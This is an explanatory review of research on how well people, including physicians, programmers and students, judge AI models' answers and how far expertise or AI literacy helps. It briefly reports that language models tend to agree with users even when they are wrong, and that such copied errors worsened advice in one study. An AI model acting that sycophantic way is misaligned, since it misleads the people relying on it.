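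Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. So people can agree about which tasks AI can do and still disagree about how much it helps. The staff may have better tools or more practice, or they may do more work that AI is good at, such as programming.

These experiences may have shaped the staff's expectations. On average, they thought that AI would be able to do 75% of their current work by 2030, while American workers put the figure for their own jobs at 28%. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups have different beliefs about AI but don't seem to have different theories of how the labour market works.

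It is unclear whether the staff's beliefs are more accurate than the public's. Staff may know about unreleased models and see the pace of improvement firsthand. But they also have a stake in the answer because their employer sells the technology, and people who expect AI to make Nobel-level discoveries are presumably more likely to apply for a job there. Inside knowledge, loyalty and self-selection would all push the answer in the same direction, so we can't tell from the 91% figure how much each contributes. The staff are also not all technical experts, since the survey covered every department. A better test of technical expertise would compare Anthropic's engineers with its lawyers, who have the same employer but different training.

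The agreement about the present is more useful for judging understanding, but it has limits too. A list of tasks that runs from emails to Nobel Prizes has some easy items, and two groups can give similar answers overall because few people in either would get those wrong. Averages can also match when individuals disagree. If half of each group thinks that AI can do a task and half thinks that it can't, the averages are the same, but half of each group is wrong. Sacher and colleagues compared the groups' answers with each other and not with AI systems' results on the eight tasks, so the survey shows that the groups have similar views of what AI can do, but not how accurate those views are.

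## Does knowing the subject help people judge a model's answers?

Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in models' answers with the accuracy of those answers. The 301 participants were Americans recruited online, most without specialist knowledge of the subjects. Each saw a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions. Some participants judged answers to multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional level, and others judged answers to trivia questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which newer models have replaced.

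### Judging without the knowledge

Participants overestimated all three models and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from each model's internal probabilities, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. So the probabilities contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations didn't convey it.

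One reason may be how the researchers obtained the explanations. For the multiple-choice questions, they recorded the answer that the model rated most likely and then asked it to explain that answer. This produces an argument for the answer even when the answer is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues also suspect that the later stage of training contributes, because people choose between replies at that stage and tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

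A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with long explanations but no better at judging them. AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that could easily be chance.

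The same experiment varied the wording of the explanations, with openings such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers did not improve. Participants who judged multiple-choice questions also had to answer them, and 82% of the time they gave the same answer as the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is still useful to someone who can look up the question or ask somebody else.

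At the end, participants estimated what percentage of similar questions they could answer correctly on each topic. Steyvers and colleagues compared people whose estimates were above 50% with those whose estimates were below. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 in the more confident group and 0.579 in the less confident group, and the ECE was 0.289 and 0.292, respectively. Neither difference was clear, and the results for PaLM 2 were similar. People who thought they knew more about a topic were not noticeably better at judging the model on it. This is weak evidence about real experts. The median self-estimate was between 30% and 45%, depending on the topic, so the more confident group probably contained few specialists, and nobody tested what its members knew.

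### What an independent check adds

One of the questions shows how knowing the subject could help someone judge an answer. It asks what two carts have in common immediately after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. The researchers had asked it to write one version of its explanation as if it were unsure, and that version included the possibility that the carts were moving in different directions. A person who knows no physics might reasonably doubt the answer after reading this, but anyone who has studied mechanics can ignore the explanation because they can see that carts stuck together must move together.

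Experts can also spot mistakes that sound sensible. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), on how physicians see AI-supported diagnosis, describes a model that suggested a large fluid infusion for a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure. Fluids help in some kinds of kidney injury, but a failing heart may not cope with them. A physician should notice this conflict, but the patient probably wouldn't.

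In both examples the expert works out an answer independently and compares it with the model's. A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a question has k options and the expert gets a share p of such questions right. Suppose also that the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the model's and spread evenly over the wrong options. If the model is right, the expert agrees with it with probability p. If the model is wrong, the expert agrees only by making the same mistake, which has probability (1 − p)/(k − 1). An expert who trusts the model when they agree and doubts it when they don't will have

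AUC = ½ + ½ [p − (1 − p)/(k − 1)]

With four options, an expert who gets 80% of the questions right has an AUC of about 0.87. Someone who guesses gets 25% right and has an AUC of 0.5, because a guess agrees with the model equally often whether the model is right or wrong. Earlier research found that online workers without special knowledge got about 35% of similar questions right. For them, the formula gives an AUC of 0.57, close to the AUC that Steyvers and colleagues observed, although their participants saw the model's answer before giving their own.

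On this account, the expert's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones comes from knowing the subject and requires no insight into the model. The formula doesn't include the model's accuracy. But the expert needs to know that accuracy to decide whether to defer when they disagree. If expert and model are each right 80% of the time, they are equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same expert should usually defer, because the model will be right in about 80% of their disagreements and the expert in only about 17% (both are wrong in the rest).

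The assumption that an expert's mistakes and a model's are unrelated is optimistic, because a question can be hard for everyone, and the expert may have learned from the same textbook that the model trained on. The check also stops being independent if either is shown the other's answer first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that when a physician mentions a suspected diagnosis, a model may build it into its reply as though it had reached the diagnosis independently. The physician may then take the reply as confirmation when it only repeats their own opinion.

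### Doctors who saw wrong advice

Before clinics used language models, researchers were already studying how experience affects responses to computer advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

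| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did as well as the others when the system was right, which suggests that they were better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, not just less trusting. But they may have gained less from the correct suggestions and made up for it by reading the images better, since the figures don't show how each group would have done without advice. Either way, experience was far from enough, because wrong suggestions still cut the most experienced group's accuracy by almost half.

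More detailed evidence on language models comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages behind its answer. Before giving a final answer, the physicians said whether each passage supported CORA's answer. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

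The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group reconsidered the question without CORA, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about it a second time. The assistant itself was right in about 87.5% of cases, based on the published counts.

In the same counts, physicians working alone were right 73% of the time on the questions CORA got right, but only 52% of the time on the questions it got wrong. Their knowledge was therefore not independent of CORA's, and it was less reliable on the questions where they needed it to catch a mistake.

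What the physicians did when they disagreed with CORA shows how well they judged it:

| | CORA right, physician wrong at first | CORA wrong, physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Switch to CORA's answer | Keep own answer |
| Physicians who did this | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |
| At least one passage seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No passage seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

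Overall, the physicians had some ability to tell when CORA was right. They gave up their own answer in 64% of cases when CORA was right and in 35% when it was wrong. Treating a switch as high confidence in CORA and a refusal as low confidence gives an AUC of about 0.64. This isn't comparable with the lay participants' 0.59 to 0.60, because it covers only cases where the physicians and CORA disagreed, and the model and questions were different.

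Much of this discrimination came from the passages, which were a useful clue. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought the passage supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But when physicians thought a passage supported CORA, they switched to its answer 77% of the time when CORA was right and abandoned a correct answer 65% of the time when CORA was wrong. Their medical knowledge then gave them little protection. Chanda and colleagues think that physicians often mistook a passage about the right disease for one that established the answer.

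It is less certain that the passages caused the mistakes, because the researchers did not vary them at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support for CORA's. Only 23 decisions involved a wrong answer with apparent support. The result still gives some reason to doubt that showing sources will let experts check a model. According to *Do I Trust the AI?*, physicians are often sceptical of models because they can't see the evidence behind a conclusion. In the dermatology study they could see some evidence, and it seemed to make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones.

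*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They didn't have to use the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

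The physicians who saw no planted errors scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who saw them. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, this gap was 18 points. These averages include three cases in which both groups saw unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap in the three cases with planted errors would be about 37 points.

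The trial shows that wrong advice misleads qualified doctors, but not how well they tell good advice from bad. Every physician had access to recommendations, so the trial can't show whether the faulty ones left doctors worse off than no advice. The researchers also didn't ask how confident the physicians were in each recommendation. A doctor who accepted two of the three planted errors might have been following ChatGPT blindly, or might have examined all six recommendations and missed two well-disguised mistakes.

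Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in clinics, compared the notes of physicians whose patients had or had not first used a chatbot called PreA. The two sets of notes could barely be distinguished by a classification analysis, which is evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also have been similar if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, or if they had always agreed with it because it was right.

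None of these studies gave laypeople the same advice, so they compare experts only with each other. O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study that does compare experts with outsiders. Its 78 workers used AI on tasks outside their own expertise. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but when they carried out the work, people whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than experts in it. This may be because experts are better at noticing which of a model's suggestions will work, or because they are better at the job with or without AI.

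### Do experts reject good advice?

Some people think the main problem with experts is that they distrust computers too much. Medical Economics, a trade publication for physicians, describes *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust and override a computer's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. The publication reports that about 75% of studies on the topic have found this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

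Trials of diagnosis suggest that medical knowledge may not be enough for physicians to judge a model's answers well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives figures from a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources. If the physicians had copied the model's answers, they might have done much better.

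That doesn't prove that the physicians distrusted the model. The researchers tested the model alone with their own requests, whereas the physicians had to write theirs and may have got worse answers. Some physicians may not have asked about the points on which they were wrong. To find out whether physicians reject good advice, one has to look at cases in which they saw it.

The dermatology study recorded this. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements where either it or the physician was right. A physician who always deferred to CORA would have been right in 78% of these disagreements, and one who never changed an answer in 22%. The physicians' final answers were right in 64%. They rejected 61 correct answers from CORA and gave up only 17 correct answers of their own, so under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance did.

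Yet the physicians were not especially stubborn. Their rates of appropriate switching and appropriate refusal were almost identical, at just over 64%. Refusing led to more errors than switching only because CORA was usually right when they disagreed, and nobody had told the physicians how accurate it was. They switched in 127 of the 219 disagreements, or 58%. Colombatto and colleagues' lay participants, who took a quiz about populations, also switched in 58% of disagreements. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were very different, but it is no evidence that experts are harder to persuade. Unlike the laypeople, the physicians became more accurate by switching.

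Always deferring may be a poor standard. The questions came from published exam collections, on which language models do particularly well, and a physician who always deferred in a clinic would catch none of the model's errors. One mistake may also do more harm than another, and Chanda and colleagues consider abandoning a correct answer the more dangerous kind. These physicians would have scored higher by deferring more, but the figures don't show that doctors in general should do so.

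Two other trials make it less plausible that experts reject good AI advice on principle, because physicians in both did better with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care than those without it, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial, so their own knowledge added little that the model lacked.

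The radiologists and the Pakistani doctors are even harder to reconcile with aversion to AI, because both groups followed bad advice often enough to seriously harm their results. The same expert can rely too little on some answers and too much on others, depending on which look convincing. In the dermatology study, physicians mostly rejected correct answers that seemed unsupported and mostly accepted wrong answers that seemed supported. A single measure of how much experts trust AI would hide both errors by averaging them.

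Testing whether aversion is *strongest* among experts requires comparing people with more and less expertise who receive the same good advice. Dratsch and colleagues' study of radiologists comes closest, and its very experienced radiologists did slightly better than the others when the suggestion was correct. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* gave 42 intermediate and senior orthopaedic physicians help from language models. It found no significant difference between the two levels in how much they benefited, but with so few physicians it could have missed one.

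### Programmers and the time they thought they saved

Programmers can check a model's work more directly than doctors can, by running it, and they are among the heaviest users of AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial to test whether they know how much it helps them (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

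| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The measured slowdown is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 2% to 39%, but almost all of that range is far from what anyone expected. Even after doing the work, the developers were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

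The developers judged their tasks fairly well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. No developer saw the same task done both with and without AI, so each had to compare the actual time with a guess at how long the task would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster than it was.

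This is evidence about usefulness, not understanding. A developer could be right that the model understood a bug and still be wrong about the time saved, because writing requests, waiting for replies and correcting the code all take time. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They may have judged individual suggestions very well, but the trial didn't measure whether the ones they rejected were worse than the ones they accepted.

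The developers slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. This makes sense if expertise lets people check a model's work but also lets them do the work quickly without the model. The model may then help least on the tasks where people can most easily check its work.

The trial is also evidence that experts don't shun AI. On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could choose whether to use it. Screen recordings show that they used it on about 84% of those tasks, although it slowed them down on average.

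The slowdown result is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the original trial and 4% less for the new recruits. Both results were compatible with no effect. They probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others declined to take part. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but consider their data a poor guide to how much.

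Technical workers believe that it does. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate for the *value* of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how the survey put the question. Speed can increase more than value if people use AI to do things they would otherwise not have bothered to do, such as building an elaborate chart for a minor result.

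METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect. METR thinks the first is more likely. It also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both were exaggerating. Two cases are too few to show how accurate the typical respondent was.

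The latest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), doesn't rely on self-reports. In this pilot from November, everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Newer models can therefore save experts a lot of time on at least one kind of work. The pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working alone. It also doesn't show whether today's developers would estimate the saving correctly.

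### When there is too much to check

As models produce more work, experts have to decide how much of it to check. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of software work at 718 companies before and after they adopted AI. Coding productivity rose more than the companies' output of finished software did. For AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, code review was part of the reason. In code review, one programmer examines another's changes before the company uses them. These reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision.

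These programmers were still checking, and apparently finding things to correct. Their experience shows that even experts who are able to check a model's work have limited time to do it. Someone with an hour to review a day's worth of generated code has to read some of it closely and trust the rest, and knowing how to program isn't enough to identify which parts are safe to skip.

When an expert lacks the time or knowledge to work out an answer, they are in the same position as the person who guesses in the calculation about independent checks. They learn nothing from agreeing with the model on that question.

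## Does knowing about AI help people judge it?

An expert who has no time to check an answer may still know something about the system that produced it. Someone who knows that models can be fluent and wrong has a reason to doubt a fluent answer on an obscure topic. Many educators hope that AI literacy, a non-specialist's knowledge of AI, will help people in this way. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes the hope that people who know more about AI will use it at least as much but check its output more.

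Some researchers measure knowledge of AI with a quiz, some ask people to rate their own knowledge, and others record how much people use AI. These measures can give conflicting results. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave 401 online workers a 17-question quiz about AI and asked how often they had used various AI tools in the past six months. People who scored higher reported using the tools less (a correlation of about −0.28), so frequent users may not be the people who know most about AI.

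### Logic problems with ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on self-rated knowledge of AI comes from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In the first study, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from American law school admission tests with help from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. A second study of 452 people gave ChatGPT to only about half of them and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

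| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 |

HIIT, a Finnish research institute, announced the work in a press release titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The second study doesn't support that claim, because people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. The first study did find a larger bias with ChatGPT, but its comparison group came from an earlier experiment by other researchers.

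The finding about AI literacy is also weaker than it sounds. Participants rated their own technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical skill with it. Those who claimed more technical understanding scored no better or worse, but they overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. By a rough calculation, someone who claimed more technical understanding than five in six participants overestimated their score by an extra 0.6 to 0.8 points out of 20. Critical appraisal was clearly related to overestimation only in the second study, and practical skill in neither.

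The correlation may come from self-confidence rather than knowledge. People who rate themselves generously would claim both more knowledge of AI and more correct answers, even if real knowledge made no difference. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little may overrate their AI literacy. A quiz like the one Tully and colleagues used would have helped separate knowledge from self-confidence.

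There was also no sign that AI literacy helped people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it. In the second study, ChatGPT users who reported more technical understanding had a slightly lower AUC, although the first study found no clear relationship. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested in the HIIT release that AI literacy "might be very technical" and do little to help people use AI well. That is plausible, since someone can know how a model predicts tokens without knowing which logic problem it will get wrong.

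These findings are about how people judge their own AI-assisted work, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people judge the model. Someone could judge ChatGPT's ability correctly but misjudge how often they improve on its answers. In practice the two judgements overlapped, because 59% of participants in the first study said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

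Participants in the first study also guessed how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would have solved alone. The average guess was 17.7, while ChatGPT averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so people overestimated the model by about as much as they overestimated themselves. The guesses varied so widely that a few people must have entered numbers above 20, but groups with no sign of this still averaged about 18. Those groups had averaged about 16.4 before the task, so working through the problems with ChatGPT moved their estimates further from the truth. This was probably because they got no feedback and didn't notice most of the mistakes.

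Other recent experiments have produced conflicting results even on whether people overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test and underestimated them by 0.5 to 0.9 of a question on average, with no clear difference between those who had AI and those who didn't. By contrast, The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model chosen because it was usually wrong on the questions. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, and paying people for correct answers raised accuracy with AI only to 16%. AI's effect on confidence seems to depend a good deal on the task and the quality of the advice.

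### The Dunning-Kruger effect

People who do badly at a task often overestimate their performance the most, while the best performers may underestimate theirs. Psychologists call this the *Dunning-Kruger effect*. Fernandes and colleagues report that it disappeared when people used ChatGPT. They reached this conclusion with a statistical model that links a person's skill at the task, θ, to two quantities:

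actual share correct = Φ(θ)

estimated share correct = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here Φ is a standard function that converts a skill level into a probability, b is a bias everyone in the group shares, and σ is the noise in their self-assessment. Suppose b is 0.5. If σ is 1, someone who gets 16% right expects 31%, and someone who gets 84% right expects 93%, so both overestimate. If σ is 1.78, the same two people expect 39% and 80%. The weaker one overestimates by more and the stronger one underestimates, which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

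For people without AI, the fitted σ was 1.78 in the earlier data and 1.53 in the second study. For ChatGPT users it was 1.01 and 1.13, neither clearly different from 1. A simpler comparison shows a smaller change. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group of ChatGPT users still overestimated by 4.5 points, and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people who score low through bad luck look overconfident. But ChatGPT users' scores were also bunched around 14, which makes it hard to compare weak performers with strong ones.

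In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) builds on this result to propose a broader theory called *metacognitive decoupling*. Under this theory, AI improves what people produce much more than what they understand, and people judge their own ability by what they produce. Koch rejects the popular idea that AI simply makes the Dunning-Kruger effect worse.

In the second study, people with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it, and their estimates of their own scores were 3.5 points higher. Self-assessment therefore rose with output, which fits one part of the theory well. But the overestimate did not grow, which is evidence against Koch's claim that AI makes people's self-assessment less accurate. The formal definition of decoupling also includes cases in which accuracy merely fails to improve, so it is hard to think of a result that would refute it.

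Koch also argues that AI flattens the usual link between competence and confidence, because even weak performers produce good work and feel sure of it. The main evidence is again the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, but their model supports the opposite conclusion. Its σ was closer to 1 with ChatGPT, which means that people's estimates followed differences in skill more closely than without it. With ChatGPT, the difference in overestimation between weak and strong performers shrank.

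Koch also uses "competence" to mean what people can do without help, which nobody measured for the ChatGPT users. Before the task, these users estimated that they would solve 11.6 of the problems without AI, and they gave the same estimate afterwards. If good output had made them feel more competent, their estimate should have risen. They seem to have credited the improvement to ChatGPT.

Koch has better evidence that good output doesn't always reflect understanding. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 students, those who practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse than the control group on a later exam without it. The review also cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence rejected AI advice they should have taken, so overconfidence can also make people rely on AI too little. Koch reasonably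 expects people with subject-matter expertise or outside feedback to be less prone to the decoupling of output from understanding, but the review offers no direct test of this.

### Less magic, more ability

Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it, and usually found that people who knew less wanted to use AI more. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people with lower quiz scores were more willing to have AI rather than a person do things like create a recipe or make up a funny story (a correlation of about −0.32). In four groups polled beforehand, between 64% and 74% of each group had predicted that people who know more about AI want to use it more.

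Lower scorers were also more likely to agree that AI "seems magical" or "seems like wizardry". Tully and colleagues think this sense of magic explains their interest in using it. Someone who doesn't know how a program could predict whether people will laugh at a joke may suppose that it has a sense of humour, and be impressed. Knowing about pattern matching lets people explain the prediction without supposing that.

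When Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 people how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and writing a news article, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI rated it slightly less capable. They were also more afraid of its effect on humanity. *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), an American Marketing Association page for marketing students, warns that selling AI as magic may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do. This might suggest that people who know less about AI overestimate it, but they can be amazed by AI and still rate it less capable, since people are more easily amazed by something they didn't expect a machine to do.

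Weizenbaum's prediction therefore looks half right. People who know how AI works find it less magical but no less capable. Similarly, explaining next-word prediction did not lower ratings of cognitive capacities in the video experiments. The surveys can't show that knowledge causes either difference, although the link between AI knowledge and AI use remained after the researchers controlled for general knowledge and enthusiasm for technology.

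Tully and colleagues' results don't show whether people who know more about AI judge it better, because the studies did not compare anyone's ratings with what AI systems could do. The closest evidence comes from a final study in which people chose between AI and a human for different kinds of task. People who scored lower on AI knowledge were keener than higher scorers to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but less keen to use it for other tasks. Higher scorers also distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of task, as a good judge would. However, whether a task seems to need human qualities may be a poor guide to what AI can do, since language models can write a passable story but have failed to count the letters in a word.

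### Numbers that looked intelligent

People with formal training in AI might do better than people who have only picked up some facts. In *The Who in XAI* (explainable AI), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. A test and a questionnaire confirmed this difference in background, and the groups were similar in age and education.

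All participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in English, another announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed only numbers. These numbers were *Q-values*, the program's estimates of how good each available action was, but the videos didn't explain this or show which number belonged to which action. Participants then ranked the robots on qualities such as intelligence, and on how much confidence they had in each one.

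The students ranked the robot that gave reasons first on every quality. But they viewed the robot with the numbers more favourably than the online workers did, and considered it more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. The online workers had no clear favourite when ranking the robots on intelligence.

Participants had to rank the robots even if they thought them equal, so a ranking alone doesn't prove a mistake, but their written reasons are more revealing. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) quotes a student who felt that mathematics had "an aura of intelligence". Many students admitted they couldn't make sense of the numbers but expected to be able to use them later, for example to diagnose a fault. Some online workers took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

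Both groups overvalued the numbers, and the students' training seems to have given them their reason for doing so. Their course had covered reinforcement learning, the method behind the robots, and they had already taken exams on it. They knew that such numbers can matter, but didn't realize how little they could learn from these ones without labels. Their error shows that technical knowledge can make an uninformative signal more persuasive. However, these were students judging explanations from a simple program, and professionals working with language models may be more careful.

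### Can a lesson help?

The simplest remedy is to tell people how models work and where they fail. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with students in their last year of high school. A random half of the students read a short text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All of them then solved math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

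Students adopted 52.1% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. But students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations, so the text probably made their reliance on ChatGPT worse.

Practice seems to work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. They then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the reply and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out important information, but the students were not told this.

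| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The workshop seems to have made students more discerning, not just more doubtful. When they judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct, students from the workshop distinguished more sharply between replies to complete and incomplete prompts. The first two rows alone might reflect only a greater reluctance to accept any suggestion, since the effect there did not differ clearly between complete and incomplete prompts. Students from the workshop also got modestly higher marks on the problems.

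The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial. Classes were assigned to the workshop by the school's timetable, and 27 students who attended it missed the test. If those students were less diligent than the rest, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was. The task may also have been easier than the one Puppart and Aru set. A student can often see that a vague reply doesn't address the question, whereas spotting a wrong answer to a mathematical puzzle may require solving it.

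Training can also improve the advice people get from a model without making them independent of it. Language models tend to agree with their users, even when the users are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people about AI and prompt writing before a ranking task. After this training, the model directly copied their incorrect rankings less often, and its advice improved. But users' errors still influenced its replies, and when they did, both the advice and the users' final results were worse.

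Questionnaires are a poor way to find out whether any of this teaching has worked. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about AI by playing the part of a model in training scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale, but not significantly higher on its items about recognising and resisting persuasion by AI. Clerc and colleagues asked students how well they knew ChatGPT's limits, how reliable they thought it was and how they monitored their own thinking. The answers did not reliably predict which students would question the chatbot or do well on the problems. Their questionnaire about AI covered attitudes as well as knowledge, and nobody had validated it for this age group, but a school that relied on such a questionnaire could still easily assume that students who feel confident about AI also use it carefully.

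## How expert predictions of AI ability have turned out

Researchers can score a forecast once its date arrives, but they can't mark a survey answer such as "current systems lack reasoning" right or wrong. Still, someone who says that models cannot reason usually expects them to remain unable to do some task, such as proving a theorem that nobody has proved before. If a model then does the task, the sceptic either underestimated the model or meant something by "reasoning" that the task doesn't require.

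A forecast also includes a guess about how quickly developers will improve their models. An expert can guess wrong and still be right about every model that exists at the time. The guess matters much less when someone claims that no language model could ever do a certain task, so such claims are better evidence of how people judge models.

### Four benchmarks in 2021

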